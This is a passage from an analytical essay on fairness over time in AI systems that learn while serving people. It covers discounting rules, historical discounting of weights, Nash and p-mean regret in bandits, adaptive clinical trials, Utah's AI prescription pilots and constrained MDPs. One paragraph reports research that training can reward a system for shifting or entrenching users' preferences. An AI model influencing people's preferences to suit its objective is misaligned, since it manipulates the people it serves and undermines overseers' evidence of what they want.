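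Asheim and colleagues' proof that stationarity also contradicts finite anonymity replaces strong Pareto with the condition that a constant stream gets worse if only its first cohort loses. Suppose that 2 for one cohort and 7 for everyone after it is exactly as good as 6 for everyone. (Such a tie must exist at some levels unless the score jumps everywhere as the level of a constant stream changes.)

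1. By stationarity, we can put a cohort at 6 in front of both streams, so (6, 2, 7, 7, …) is as good as 6 forever.
2. By finite anonymity, (2, 6, 7, 7, …) is too.
3. Therefore (2, 6, 7, 7, …) is as good as (2, 7, 7, 7, …).
4. By stationarity, we can remove the 2 from both, so (6, 7, 7, …) is as good as 7 forever.

This contradicts the condition, because the first cohort has lost a point. Asheim and colleagues conjectured that the contradiction would remain even for scores that jump everywhere. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, October 2026) disproved this. The paper's rule compares two streams using a list of thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the list begins with 5, 3.33, 6.67 and 7.5, and it eventually includes every fraction of the scale. The rule counts the cohorts below each threshold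 in turn and prefers the stream with fewer at the first threshold where the counts differ.

An agent with this rule could treat all dates alike, keep to its plans and use the same rule every month. But the rule is hard to defend. Plan B comes last because it has twelve cohorts below 5 and the other plans have none. If the list began with 6.67 instead, Plan B would come first, because only twelve of its cohorts are below that level and the other plans have infinitely many. The rule would also rank a thousand cohorts at 0 followed by 5 forever above 4.99 for everyone.

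A better solution is to stop requiring a score for every welfare stream. Asheim and colleagues note that undiscounted totals and leximin can satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity if they leave some pairs of streams unranked. Average overtaking also satisfies all three, and it ranks all the streams that stationary policies produce in a finite MDP. So an agent that only adds up welfare can be impartial between dates and still keep to its plans. These two goals conflict again when designers want a score that also protects the worst-off or the distant future, or when the agent serves people who discount differently.

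### A learning year that never starts

Chichilnisky's rule can also make an agent break its plans. In the earlier example, welfare falls from 6 to 2 for a learning year, then stays at 7. The rule puts half of its weight on the distant future and spreads the other half over the years, with weights that halve each year. Starting now scores 5.75, starting in a year scores 6.125, and never starting scores 6, so the agent plans to start in a year. But if it applies the same rule a year later, the scores are the same and it postpones again. If it does this every year, welfare stays at 6 forever, which scores lower than the plan it first chose.

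To keep to its plans, the agent would have to reduce the weight of the discounted sum over time, to about 0.1% of the total after ten years. It would then put everyone at 0 for a decade to gain about 0.006 points permanently. That matches its preferences at the start, when the people served in years 11 to 20 counted for very little, but those people would have good reason to object.

Asheim and colleagues observe that one can read Chichilnisky's rule as a compromise between a principal who discounts the future and one who doesn't. Similar problems arise whenever an agent serves principals with different discount factors.

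### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and can do one or the other at each step. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the discounted total for work plus the discounted total for play.

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
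| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which has a value of 1.00 and is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem extends beyond this example. The theorem assumes that the objectives and their combination all rank uncertain prospects by expected value and are time consistent. It also assumes that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂.

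Suppose two possible futures differ in value by d₁ for work and d₂ for play, as judged tomorrow. If we discount each objective separately and then add, the difference as judged today is

w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂.

If we add first and then apply the combined agent's own discount factor γ, it is

γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

The two expressions must be equal whatever d₁ and d₂ are, which is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, no γ works. Objectives with different discount factors therefore cannot be combined into a single *Markovian* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action.

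### Weights that remember the past

Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is now worth 0.25 and working 0.27, so the agent works, as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, not its whole history.

Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of people's discounted welfare is time consistent only if the weights change in exactly this way. The patient side steadily gains influence. After ten steps, work's relative weight is about 357 times its starting value.

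*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) works out what such an agent should do. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and then raise each one's earnings to $6 million a year. Alice's annual discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The sum of their discounted payoffs, in millions, is 13.0 if the expansion happens at once, 14.1 if it happens after two years and 13.5 if it never happens.

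Two years is the best delay, but an agent that restarted the calculation every year would always wait two more years. It needs a counter to know when the wait is over. Bahmani and colleagues show that the best plan needs only such a counter, and that an agent can compute the plan efficiently if the discount factors are not extremely close together. From some date on, the agent follows the most patient principal and consults the others only to break ties. This is efficient by the principals' own valuations at the start, but it means Bob has almost no say in the hotel's later years because he was impatient in the first.

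### Rule by the first generation

History-dependent weights keep the agent to the plan that was best at the first step. If each step of the example is a separate generation, every generation would prefer to play once and have all later generations work, but only the first gets the plan it prefers.

An older result held that certain standard conditions on collective choice, together with stationarity, make the first generation a dictator. In *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2019) prove that no rule meets all of those conditions. A modified version of stationarity does allow a rule, but that rule gives priority to generations strictly in chronological order, so the second generation's preferences count only where the first is indifferent.

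Pitis points out that even if every generation gets a positive weight, some finite group at the start can still decide the outcome when there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded. Another approach is to ignore time and choose the stationary policy with the best average value, which is to work forever. But then the first generation gets 3.00 when it could have had 3.20, even though every later generation gets 3.00 either way.

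Pitis's compromise is *historical discounting*, which lets old preferences fade. After each step, the new weight of an objective is

η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (weight the present generation would give it),

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the first generation rules forever, and with η = 0, each generation starts afresh. (This differs from Kumar and Yeoh's past-discounting, in which it is past benefits that fade.)

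To test it, Pitis supposes that over the first ten steps the agent's principals stop wanting ordinary play and come to value occasional play after a long break, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| η | What the agent does before it settles into playing every 10 steps | Value for the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, then works for 14 steps | 3.105 |
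| 0.98 | Plays once, then works for 50 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first generation loses only 0.002 and later generations eventually get what they want, though they wait 50 steps for a change that was complete after ten. The loss is small because the first generation cares little about the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives everything after step 50 about 0.5% of the total weight. With a factor of 0.99, it would give those steps about 60% and lose much more by giving up control. The compromise therefore works best when the first generation is short-sighted, and the theory does not determine the right η.

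### Should an agent keep to its plans?

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis includes time consistency in a minimal characterisation of rational planning, and argues that without such structure we could infer little about an agent's future behaviour from its past. But the 2023 paper makes a strong case against letting time consistency settle long-term policy, because people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Asheim and colleagues think a planner can be rational without stationary preferences if it knows it may not follow its plans and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow.

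Millner and Heal think the answer depends on whether the same people are present throughout. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more than Bertha. A planner who uses the same rule at every date would ignore the past and divide what is left equally, taking money from Bertha. Most people would find this unfair. But when a country extracts oil over many generations, Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own preferences afresh, because earlier and later generations have no voice in the decision.

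For patients who return every month, the twins are the better comparison. If these patients accepted Plan B's first year because they expected 7 afterwards, the operators should not start a second learning year merely because the first is over. The oil example gives only limited support for revision. Millner and Heal use it to describe how groups behave, without claiming that they should behave that way. A new cohort of patients also usually has no more control over an AI system than earlier cohorts had.

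It also matters why the agent revises its plan. Responding to new evidence can be time-consistent, because a plan can specify in advance what to do if a drug turns out to be harmful. The weakest reason to depart from a plan is that time has passed. In the opening example, the second cohort falls from 4 to 0 although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind, and it would be hard to explain to that cohort why it lost its protection. A change in what people value is a better reason, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) lists revising trade-offs when priorities change as one of the things a continually learning agent should do.

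### What a revising agent needs from its overseers

Overseers who approve a plan need to know whether the agent will follow it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of agent with an example about joining a gym. At the start, the agent values going home at 0, joining and then going home at −1, and joining and then exercising at 1. Once it has joined, however, it would rather go home than exercise. A naive agent joins and goes home, a sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins, and a resolute agent joins and exercises. If an overseer asked them at the start which outcome they liked best, all three would say joining and exercising. A better test is to put the agent in the later situation and see what it chooses.

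Foresight does not always solve the problem. In the Procrastinator's Peril, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so playing is always worth 0.2 more than working, and even a sophisticated agent plays forever. The agent would work only if it expected one lapse to lead to many. For example, if playing again meant playing forever, it would compare 3.00 for working with 1.00 for playing. Overseers could make one lapse lead to more in this way, or block a second round of play.

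Asheim and colleagues find something similar in a model of saving. Under Chichilnisky's rule, generations that base their saving only on their present capital save no more than they would under ordinary discounting. They can do better if each preserves a larger stock as long as all its predecessors did. Under rank discounting, later generations would keep to the best plan, but there is also a stable pattern in which every generation runs down the capital. A generation that expects its successors to do this has no reason to save, because the score will be zero whatever it does. Overseers of a long-running service would therefore have to establish which pattern each version of the agent can expect from the next.

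They also have to preserve the agent's memory. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that forcing a stationary policy on a problem whose best strategy changes over time violates time consistency. A software update that erased Pitis's stored weights would have the same effect as giving a new generation full control, so the agent in the example would play once after every update. Pitis considers deliberate resets at fixed intervals as an alternative to historical discounting, but an accidental reset would change whose preferences count without anyone deciding to change it.

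If the agent should follow changes in people's preferences, someone has to judge which changes are genuine. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who considered fewer features of each case in later sessions. They may have formed a settled view, which an AI should follow, or they may have stopped paying attention. The agent is a poor judge of this because it can influence people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods can reward a system for changing what users want, or for locking in the preferences they already have. An agent that scores well by keeping to its plan would benefit if people never asked it to change, so overseers need evidence of people's preferences that comes from a source the agent does not control.

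## Who should bear the cost of a system's learning?

Under Plan B, twelve cohorts get 2 because the system has not yet learned to treat people well. Computer scientists study this kind of loss with the *bandit problem*. An agent has k possible actions, called arms, and each arm i has an average reward μᵢ that the agent doesn't know. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one arm and observes a random reward from it. It has to balance exploring (trying arms to learn about them) against exploiting (using the arm that looks best so far). The name refers to slot machines, but according to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), the original motivation was to design ethical medical trials that produce useful data with as little harm to patients as possible.

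Suppose a different patient arrives in each round and the arms are drugs. Let μ* be the average reward of the best drug and Iₜ the drug that patient t receives. The agent's *average regret* is

μ* − (E[μ_{I₁}] + E[μ_{I₂}] + … + E[μ_{I_T}])/T,

where E[μ_{Iₜ}] is patient t's expected reward before anyone knows which drug the agent will choose.

No algorithm can guarantee an average regret below a constant times √(k/T) in every case, and good algorithms come close. But this standard permits very bad treatment of the earliest patients. Giving the first √(kT) patients nothing would add only μ*√(k/T) to the average regret, which is of the same order. With two drugs and a million patients, about 1,400 people would go untreated. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) makes the same criticism of algorithms with optimal average regret. The number of neglected patients can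 keep growing with T, although their share has to shrink.

Plan B's average regret, measured against a best possible level of 7, is 0.5 after ten years and 0.05 after a century. Simple regret, another common measure, covers only the last round, so Plan B's is zero from month 13.

### Nash regret and p-mean regret

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, replace the average with the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare applied to expected rewards. *Nash regret* is

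μ* − (E[μ_{I₁}] × E[μ_{I₂}] × … × E[μ_{I_T}])^(1/T).

Over ten years, Plan B's Nash regret is 0.82. If the first year's level were 0.01 instead of 2, average regret would rise only from 0.5 to 0.7, but Nash regret would rise to 3.36.

Barman and colleagues give an algorithm whose Nash regret is at most a constant times √(k log T / T). Nash regret is never lower than average regret, so no algorithm can do much better.

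*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to *p-mean regret*, which is μ* minus the p-mean of the expected rewards. Setting p = 1 gives average regret, letting p approach 0 gives Nash regret, and lower values of p are stricter. The guarantees require every drug to have a minimum average reward. This minimum falls as T grows, but with two drugs and a million patients it is still above 1, the highest reward the model allows, so the guarantees don't apply to any trial of that size.

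*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) removed this requirement with a simple method called Welfarist-UCB. The agent first gives all the drugs equally often, in random order, until one has shown a clear benefit. It then switches to *upper confidence bound* (UCB), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each drug's average result so far and picks the drug with the highest total. The bonus is larger for drugs the agent has tried less often.

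For p between 0 and 1, the method's regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. For negative p, the upper bound was proportional to k^((|p|+1)/2)/√T, and nobody knew how much of this was unavoidable. The 2026 paper on the price of fairness settled the question by showing that when p is below −1, the best achievable rate is k^(|p|/2)/√T, again ignoring logarithms. Strict fairness therefore requires many patients. With ten drugs, a guarantee on average regret becomes meaningful once T is well above 10, but a guarantee for p = −5 requires T to be well above 100,000.

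### Does exploring first protect early patients?

The algorithm can be fair even though it starts by giving each patient one of k drugs at random. Each early patient has a one in k chance of getting the best drug, so their expected reward is at least μ*/k, where μ* is the best drug's expected reward. With that minimum, Nash regret stays low as long as this exploration phase takes up only a small share of the T rounds.

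Barman and colleagues show that UCB alone provides no such minimum. In their example, one drug always gives a reward of 1 and the other practically never works. UCB tries the useless drug only a few times, but the dates of those trials are almost completely predictable. Patients who arrive on those dates have expected rewards of almost zero, so the geometric mean is also almost zero. The table applies the published formulas to this example with a million patients.

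| | Patients given the useless drug | Average regret | Nash regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB alone | 28 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |
| Barman and colleagues' algorithm | about 50,500 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Welfarist-UCB | about 960 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

UCB alone has the worst Nash regret, yet it gives the useless drug to the fewest people. (Researchers choose the constants in such algorithms to make the proofs work, so practical versions could explore less.)

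The agent could also reduce UCB's Nash regret without exploring more. It could pair each of the 28 patients who would otherwise get the useless drug with one who would get the good drug, then toss a coin to decide who gets which drug. Nash regret would fall from 1 to 0.00004, but 28 people would still get the useless drug.

So low Nash regret mostly protects early patients from being certain to get a bad drug because of when they arrived. This has some value, since a fair lottery is better than being singled out. But it can still let more patients get the bad drug than most doctors would accept. It also doesn't guarantee each patient a fair chance. With a Nash regret of 0.001 over a million patients, one of them can still have an expected reward of practically zero.

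Negative values of p do guarantee every patient a minimum expected reward, equal to the p-mean divided by T^(1/|p|). For p = −5 and a million patients, that minimum is about one sixteenth of the p-mean.

These methods also assume that no drug is harmful on average. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury justify this by noting that researchers normally screen treatments before a trial. That is reasonable, but it means that the screening, not the regret measure, protects against serious harm.

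UCB-HARE, an algorithm in the 2026 paper, does somewhat more for early patients. It looks for an "anchor", a drug that clearly does some good, without waiting to find the best one. From then on, it pairs every risky trial with a treatment using the anchor to keep expected rewards above a minimum, though some patients still get the risky drug.

### What happens in a single run

*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, October 2026) criticises Nash regret for taking expectations before the geometric mean. A trial happens only once, and each patient gets one treatment, so an average over imaginary repetitions may hide what the patients go through. Ghosh proposes taking the geometric mean within each run, then averaging over runs.

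Suppose an agent treats one patient in each of two rounds. One drug gives a welfare of 9 and the other gives 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can give each patient a different drug, in random order, or it can pick one drug at random and give it to both.

| | Expected welfare of each patient | Actual outcomes | Nash regret, expectations first | Nash regret, geometric mean first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
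| Different drugs | 5 | 9 and 1, in either order | 4 | 6 |
| Same drug | 5 | 9 and 9, or 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 |

The original measure ranks the two policies equally because each patient expects 5 under both. Ghosh's measure reflects the inequality within a run. If one patient gets 9 and the other gets 1, the run scores 3, the geometric mean. Giving both patients the same drug scores either 9 or 1, for an average of 5.

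But half of the time, the policy it ranks higher gives nobody the good drug, and the agent learns nothing about the drug it didn't pick. Ghosh also proposes a limit on regret that must hold in the actual run with high probability, which can reverse the ranking. Splitting the drugs always gives a regret of 6, while using the same drug gives 0 or 8. A limit that holds 90% of the time would therefore have to be at least 8 for the same drug, but only 6 for different drugs.

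Barman and colleagues considered Ghosh's first measure in 2022 but set it aside because it doesn't assess each patient's prospects separately. They also rejected applying the geometric mean to patients' actual results, since even the best drug sometimes fails and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Ghosh's measure has a milder form of this problem, because using a drug with an average reward of zero even once makes the product for the whole run zero. Ghosh therefore requires every drug to do at least some good on average. Under that condition, Ghosh proves that an algorithm can achieve nearly the same rate as before, √(k log T / T), on both new measures.

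The new algorithm also starts by exploring every drug equally. With two drugs, a million patients and the published constants, at least 52,000 people get the worse drug before the agent starts to favour the better one. Ghosh is right about what the original measure hides, but even after changing the order of the calculation, an early loss still counts for less as T grows.

### Clinical trials

Doctors have argued about the same problem for decades. In a standard trial of two treatments, each participant has an equal chance of getting either one, and the results benefit later patients. An adaptive trial shifts the odds towards the treatment that is doing better. If a trial has 100 patients and the odds move from 50:50 to 80:20 halfway through, about 35 patients get the worse treatment instead of 50, and everyone who gains from the change joined in the second half.

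Defenders say a doctor shouldn't ignore evidence that one treatment is better. Early participants also have little reason to complain, since their odds are the same as in a standard trial. Critics reply that uneven groups give weaker evidence. In this example, the trial would need about 10% more patients for the same precision. Patients who can wait also have a reason to join late, which leaves the worst odds to those too ill to wait.

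In a famous extreme case, a University of Michigan trial published in 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues tested ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, on newborns with respiratory failure. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The odds of being assigned ECMO then rose so much that the next ten babies all got it, and all survived. The trial gave only one baby the treatment that did worse, but such a small control group didn't convince everyone that ECMO was better.

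A British trial in the 1990s randomly assigned 185 babies, with equal odds, to treatment with or without ECMO. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 in the other group. The trial provided much better evidence, but about 24 fewer babies in the second group would have died if they had received ECMO and it had worked as well for them.

### Self-driving cars

The usual argument for deploying self-driving cars early is that waiting also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND Corporation, 2017) compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier deployment saved more lives in nearly all of the scenarios, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

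Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers from the start reduce expected deaths in every period, so no cohort has to sacrifice for later ones. The argument for deploying them therefore doesn't support Plan B, and it is much weaker if the first cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to take part, are also at risk.

The safety record since then is encouraging. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles of driving its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That is too few miles to say much about deaths, since American drivers cause roughly one death per 80 million miles. A good record for one company also doesn't show that early deployment by another would be safe.

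### Extra supervision

Utah's pilot with Nolla Derm protects early patients by having a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The checks then loosen. ASCO AI in Oncology adds that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

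If that rate holds, a doctor would object to fewer than 4 of the first 100 prescriptions and could stop them in time. A doctor would object to fewer than 20 of the next 500, but only after patients had received them. Later patients get the least checking, although the system should have improved by then.

Supervision works best against common errors. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 600 patients without one it could still be 0.5% (with 95% confidence). Rare harms will probably first appear in patients who come after the checks have loosened. A careful operator would therefore consider how serious an undetected error could be, as well as the number of patients so far, before loosening checks. For acne creams, 600 patients may be enough, but Utah's pilot with Doctronic, the prescription renewal service, involves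 riskier drugs. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), but the pilot continued.

### Consent and compensation

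Consent works well when people know they are early users and have a decent alternative, but many operators don't ask for it. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a learning system that acts against suspected abusers on social networks. Its developers relied on the networks' permission instead of asking users individually, partly because people might behave differently if they knew about the study and those who agreed might not be typical. These are fair scientific reasons, but a company's permission doesn't show that its users would have agreed. The developers also point out that recent studies of millions of users on Reddit, Facebook and Google Chrome don't discuss consent.

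Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, offer a partial substitute. Given what their system knows, it never makes a person's expected outcome worse than what they would get alone, and they prove that it can still learn to perform almost optimally. Suppose patients can get 6 elsewhere and the system already knows a drug worth 7. It could then give a random quarter of patients an untested drug with an expected value of 3 and give the rest the known drug, because each patient's expected value before the draw would still be 6. Most people might accept such a lottery if someone explained it to them. Plan B would fail this test because the expected value for its first patients is only 2.

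Compensation can close that gap if money can make up for the loss. If operators could transfer welfare points between cohorts, they could borrow 4 points for each of Plan B's first 12 cohorts and take 1 point from each later cohort until the debt is repaid. Everyone would then get 6 points until month 60, or month 64 with 3% annual interest, and 7 afterwards. No cohort would be worse off than under Plan A. In practice, money can't undo a serious side effect, and operators would need to know who had lost and by how much.

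Utah's agreements with AI companies can include restitution to users (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). But patients ordinarily pay for the services. Nolla's starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), and a Doctronic renewal costs $4 (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). Making such services free for the first patients would be a simple improvement.

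### Random order of arrival

If operators drew lots to decide who is served first, chance rather than identity would determine who gets worse results while the system learns. In a ten-year service that treats each person once, everyone would expect 6.5 from Plan B before the draw, but the twelve cohorts served first would still get 2.

The main benefit of a lottery is that it breaks the link between being early and being disadvantaged. People who can't easily see a doctor may be the first to sign up for an app that prescribes. Standard algorithms can make this kind of inequality worse. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, proves that policies with the lowest possible regret put the burden of exploration on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. Fairer policies reduce total reward only slightly, and Baek illustrates them with doses of the blood thinner warfarin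 for patients of different races and ages.

However, a lottery needs a waiting list. It suits a new service with more applicants than places, but operators can't randomise the timing of an illness or a refugee family's arrival.

### Learning without experimenting on anyone

Simulation lets a system make its first mistakes without hurting anyone. *The Bandit Whisperer* (2024) tests a method for allocating service calls in a mobile health programme, using anonymised records from people who had agreed to join. It says that any real deployment would still require comprehensive field tests. A simulator built from past records can reproduce how people responded to past treatments, but its predictions about new ones are only guesses. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) similarly notes that learning from stored data works only if the earlier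 policy had tried enough different actions.

If patients differ enough, giving each of them the treatment that looks best may already produce the data the system needs. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan et al., 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and looks for conditions under which it is unnecessary. Designers should check whether their system meets such conditions before they deliberately experiment on anyone.

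### Limits on exploration

Another option is to limit how much worse than a known baseline the system may do while it learns. Some limits apply to the running total, so earlier good results can offset later bad ones. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the limit in every round, and keeps the system within it by mixing the baseline action with a small amount of random variation.

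Suppose the baseline is Plan A's welfare of 6 and no cohort's average may fall more than 10% below it. Each month, the system could then treat 15% of patients experimentally, with a welfare of 2, while the rest stay at 6, for an average of 5.4. If learning depends only on the number of patients treated experimentally, it would take 80 months instead of 12. The total loss compared with Plan A is 48 points either way, but 80 cohorts lose 0.6 each instead of 12 cohorts losing 4 each. Slower learning leaves later cohorts worse off, because welfare reaches 7 in month 81 instead of month 13. Compared with Plan B, the cohorts of months 13 to 80 lose 1.6 points each, or about 109 in total, while the first twelve gain about 41 in total.

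Just as many people get 2 as under Plan B, unless the system can learn from small changes, such as slightly different doses, that make each patient only slightly worse off. But the slower pace makes consent and compensation more practical. The operators need only 15% of each month's patients to volunteer, and they could stop early if the experiments showed that the promised improvement was not coming.

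## May good periods make up for bad ones?

Under Plan B, a patient who stays long enough gets months at 7 to offset a first year at 2, but one who leaves after that year gets no such compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether gains to other people can justify that patient's loss. A designer who lets an agent offset a bad month with a good one takes a side in this dispute.

### Within one life and between lives

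John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. An hour in the dentist's chair is worthwhile for someone who avoids a toothache later, but that person would not have the same reason to accept the pain if it spared only someone else a toothache.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, test this idea with two ten-year-olds, Albert and Bob, whose poor sight gives each a welfare of 0.8. Perfect sight would raise it to 1. A stranger can prevent an unpredictable event or let it happen. In the first version, the event gives Albert an even chance of rising to 1 or falling to, say, 0.65, while Bob stays at 0.8. In the second, the event is equally likely to raise Bob to 1 or lower Albert to 0.65. The stranger could justify the first gamble to Albert as the best choice for him, but could only say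 of the second that Albert bore the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some losses would be acceptable in the first version but not in the second.

Neither adding up welfare nor a dislike of unequal outcomes can explain this, because both versions have an expected total of 1.625 and end with the children at either 1 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.65. The difference lies in the children's prospects. Albert can expect 0.825 in the first version but only 0.725 in the second, where Bob can expect 0.9. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a theory that considers these prospects can explain the difference, either because unequal chances are unfair or because they give the person with the worse chances a stronger claim.

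Plan B produces the same welfare stream whether the patients stay or leave, so rules that compare welfare streams cannot distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, a designer would have to score each person's time with the service instead of each month.

Utilitarians reply that people sometimes have to accept losses for the sake of others. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help the poor already agrees. Brink (1993) argues in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory* that a theory can respect the separateness of persons and still add up welfare, as long as it gives priority to the worse-off. But neither point supports Plan B much. High earners can pay a tax and still be better off than the people it helps, whereas the twelve cohorts that bear the burden of Plan B are the worst-off of all.

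A better argument for Plan B relies on the choice being repeated. Derek Parfit imagined a community of just over a million people and a series of choices, one for each person, between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone else an extra minute. Choosing the year every time gives everybody one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time gives everybody about two. Similarly, someone who uses many new services over a lifetime may be an early user of a few and a late user of most. If a tenth of their months fall in learning periods, they average 6.5 when every service follows Plan B and 6 when every service follows Plan A. They therefore gain more from Plan B as a late user than they lose as an early one. But this is true only for people who are late users often enough, and a patient with a rare disease may be an early user every time.

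### Whole lives and single months

Many egalitarians think equality should be judged by how much people receive over their complete lives. Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, distinguish this view from two others. Corresponding segments egalitarianism compares people at the same stage of life, and simultaneous segments egalitarianism compares them at the same date.

The philosophers Dennis McKerlie and Larry Temkin question the complete lives view with cases in which people change places. Suppose one group has a welfare of 8 and another has 2, and they swap halfway through life. Everyone averages 5 over their lives, yet the groups are very unequal at every moment. Critics reply that such cases seem unjust because of features other than the inequality. If the groups are lords and serfs, for instance, people may really be objecting to domination.

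The table applies the three views to four services, treating a person's time with the service as the life in question.

| Service | Equal over whole stays? | Equal at the same stage? | Equal at the same date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, same patients throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B, new patients every month | No | No | Yes |
| Each patient gets 2 in their first month and 7 in the next eleven, whenever they join | Yes | Yes | No |
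| Two groups swap levels of 8 and 2 halfway through | Yes | No | No |

Comparing people at the same date gives no reason to object to Plan B, because everyone treated in month 3 gets 2. It also gives no reason to compensate anyone for past inequality. So if patients come and go, a designer who wants to protect the first ones needs to compare people across dates.

Nobody in the first row is worse off than anyone else by any of the three comparisons. One can still object to the first year if it matters how badly off a person is at the time. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, argues that egalitarian values can reasonably apply to people at particular times, and even to choices within one person's life. He finds this view easier to defend when the value is priority to the badly off than when it is equality.

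Suppose a clinic has one free appointment, which would raise either of two patients by 2 points this month. The first patient is at 1 this month and at 7 in each of the other nine months of their treatment. The second is at 5 in all ten months. The second patient has the lower total, 50 points against 64, so they would get the appointment if priority went to whoever is worse off over the whole period. An emergency doctor would instead treat the first patient, who is worse off this month, without asking about their other months. But always giving priority to the worst month would go too far, since it would forbid an operation that puts a willing patient at 1 for a month and at 9 afterwards.

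### Constraints that let violations cancel

Engineers face the same question when they give an agent a minimum standard to meet. In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, such as safety, at or above a threshold c. Learning takes place over K episodes, and Vₖ is the expected total of the second quantity in episode k. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up the shortfalls. The first lets them cancel:

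(c − V₁) + (c − V₂) + … + (c − V_K)

The second does not:

[c − V₁]₊ + [c − V₂]₊ + … + [c − V_K]₊

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. (The paper calls the two sums weak and strong regret.)

Suppose each month is an episode and the floor is 5. Plan B falls 3 points short in each of the first 12 months, so its non-cancelling violation reaches 36 by month 12 and stays there. Each later month is 2 points above the floor, so the cancelling violation returns to zero at month 30 and reaches −60 after five years. Plans A and C never violate the floor. A service that alternated monthly between 3 and 7 would have no cancelling violation after any even number of months, but its non-cancelling violation would reach 120 in ten years.

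This kind of alternation occurs in practice. Many algorithms for constrained MDPs put a price λ on violations and adjust it after each episode:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(c − Vₖ)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. (They also cap the price.) A violation raises the price, which makes the agent more cautious. Once the agent is well above the threshold, the price falls and it takes more risks again. Müller and colleagues explain that such an agent can keep swinging between unsafe and overcautious policies that are safe only on average. They point out that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before.

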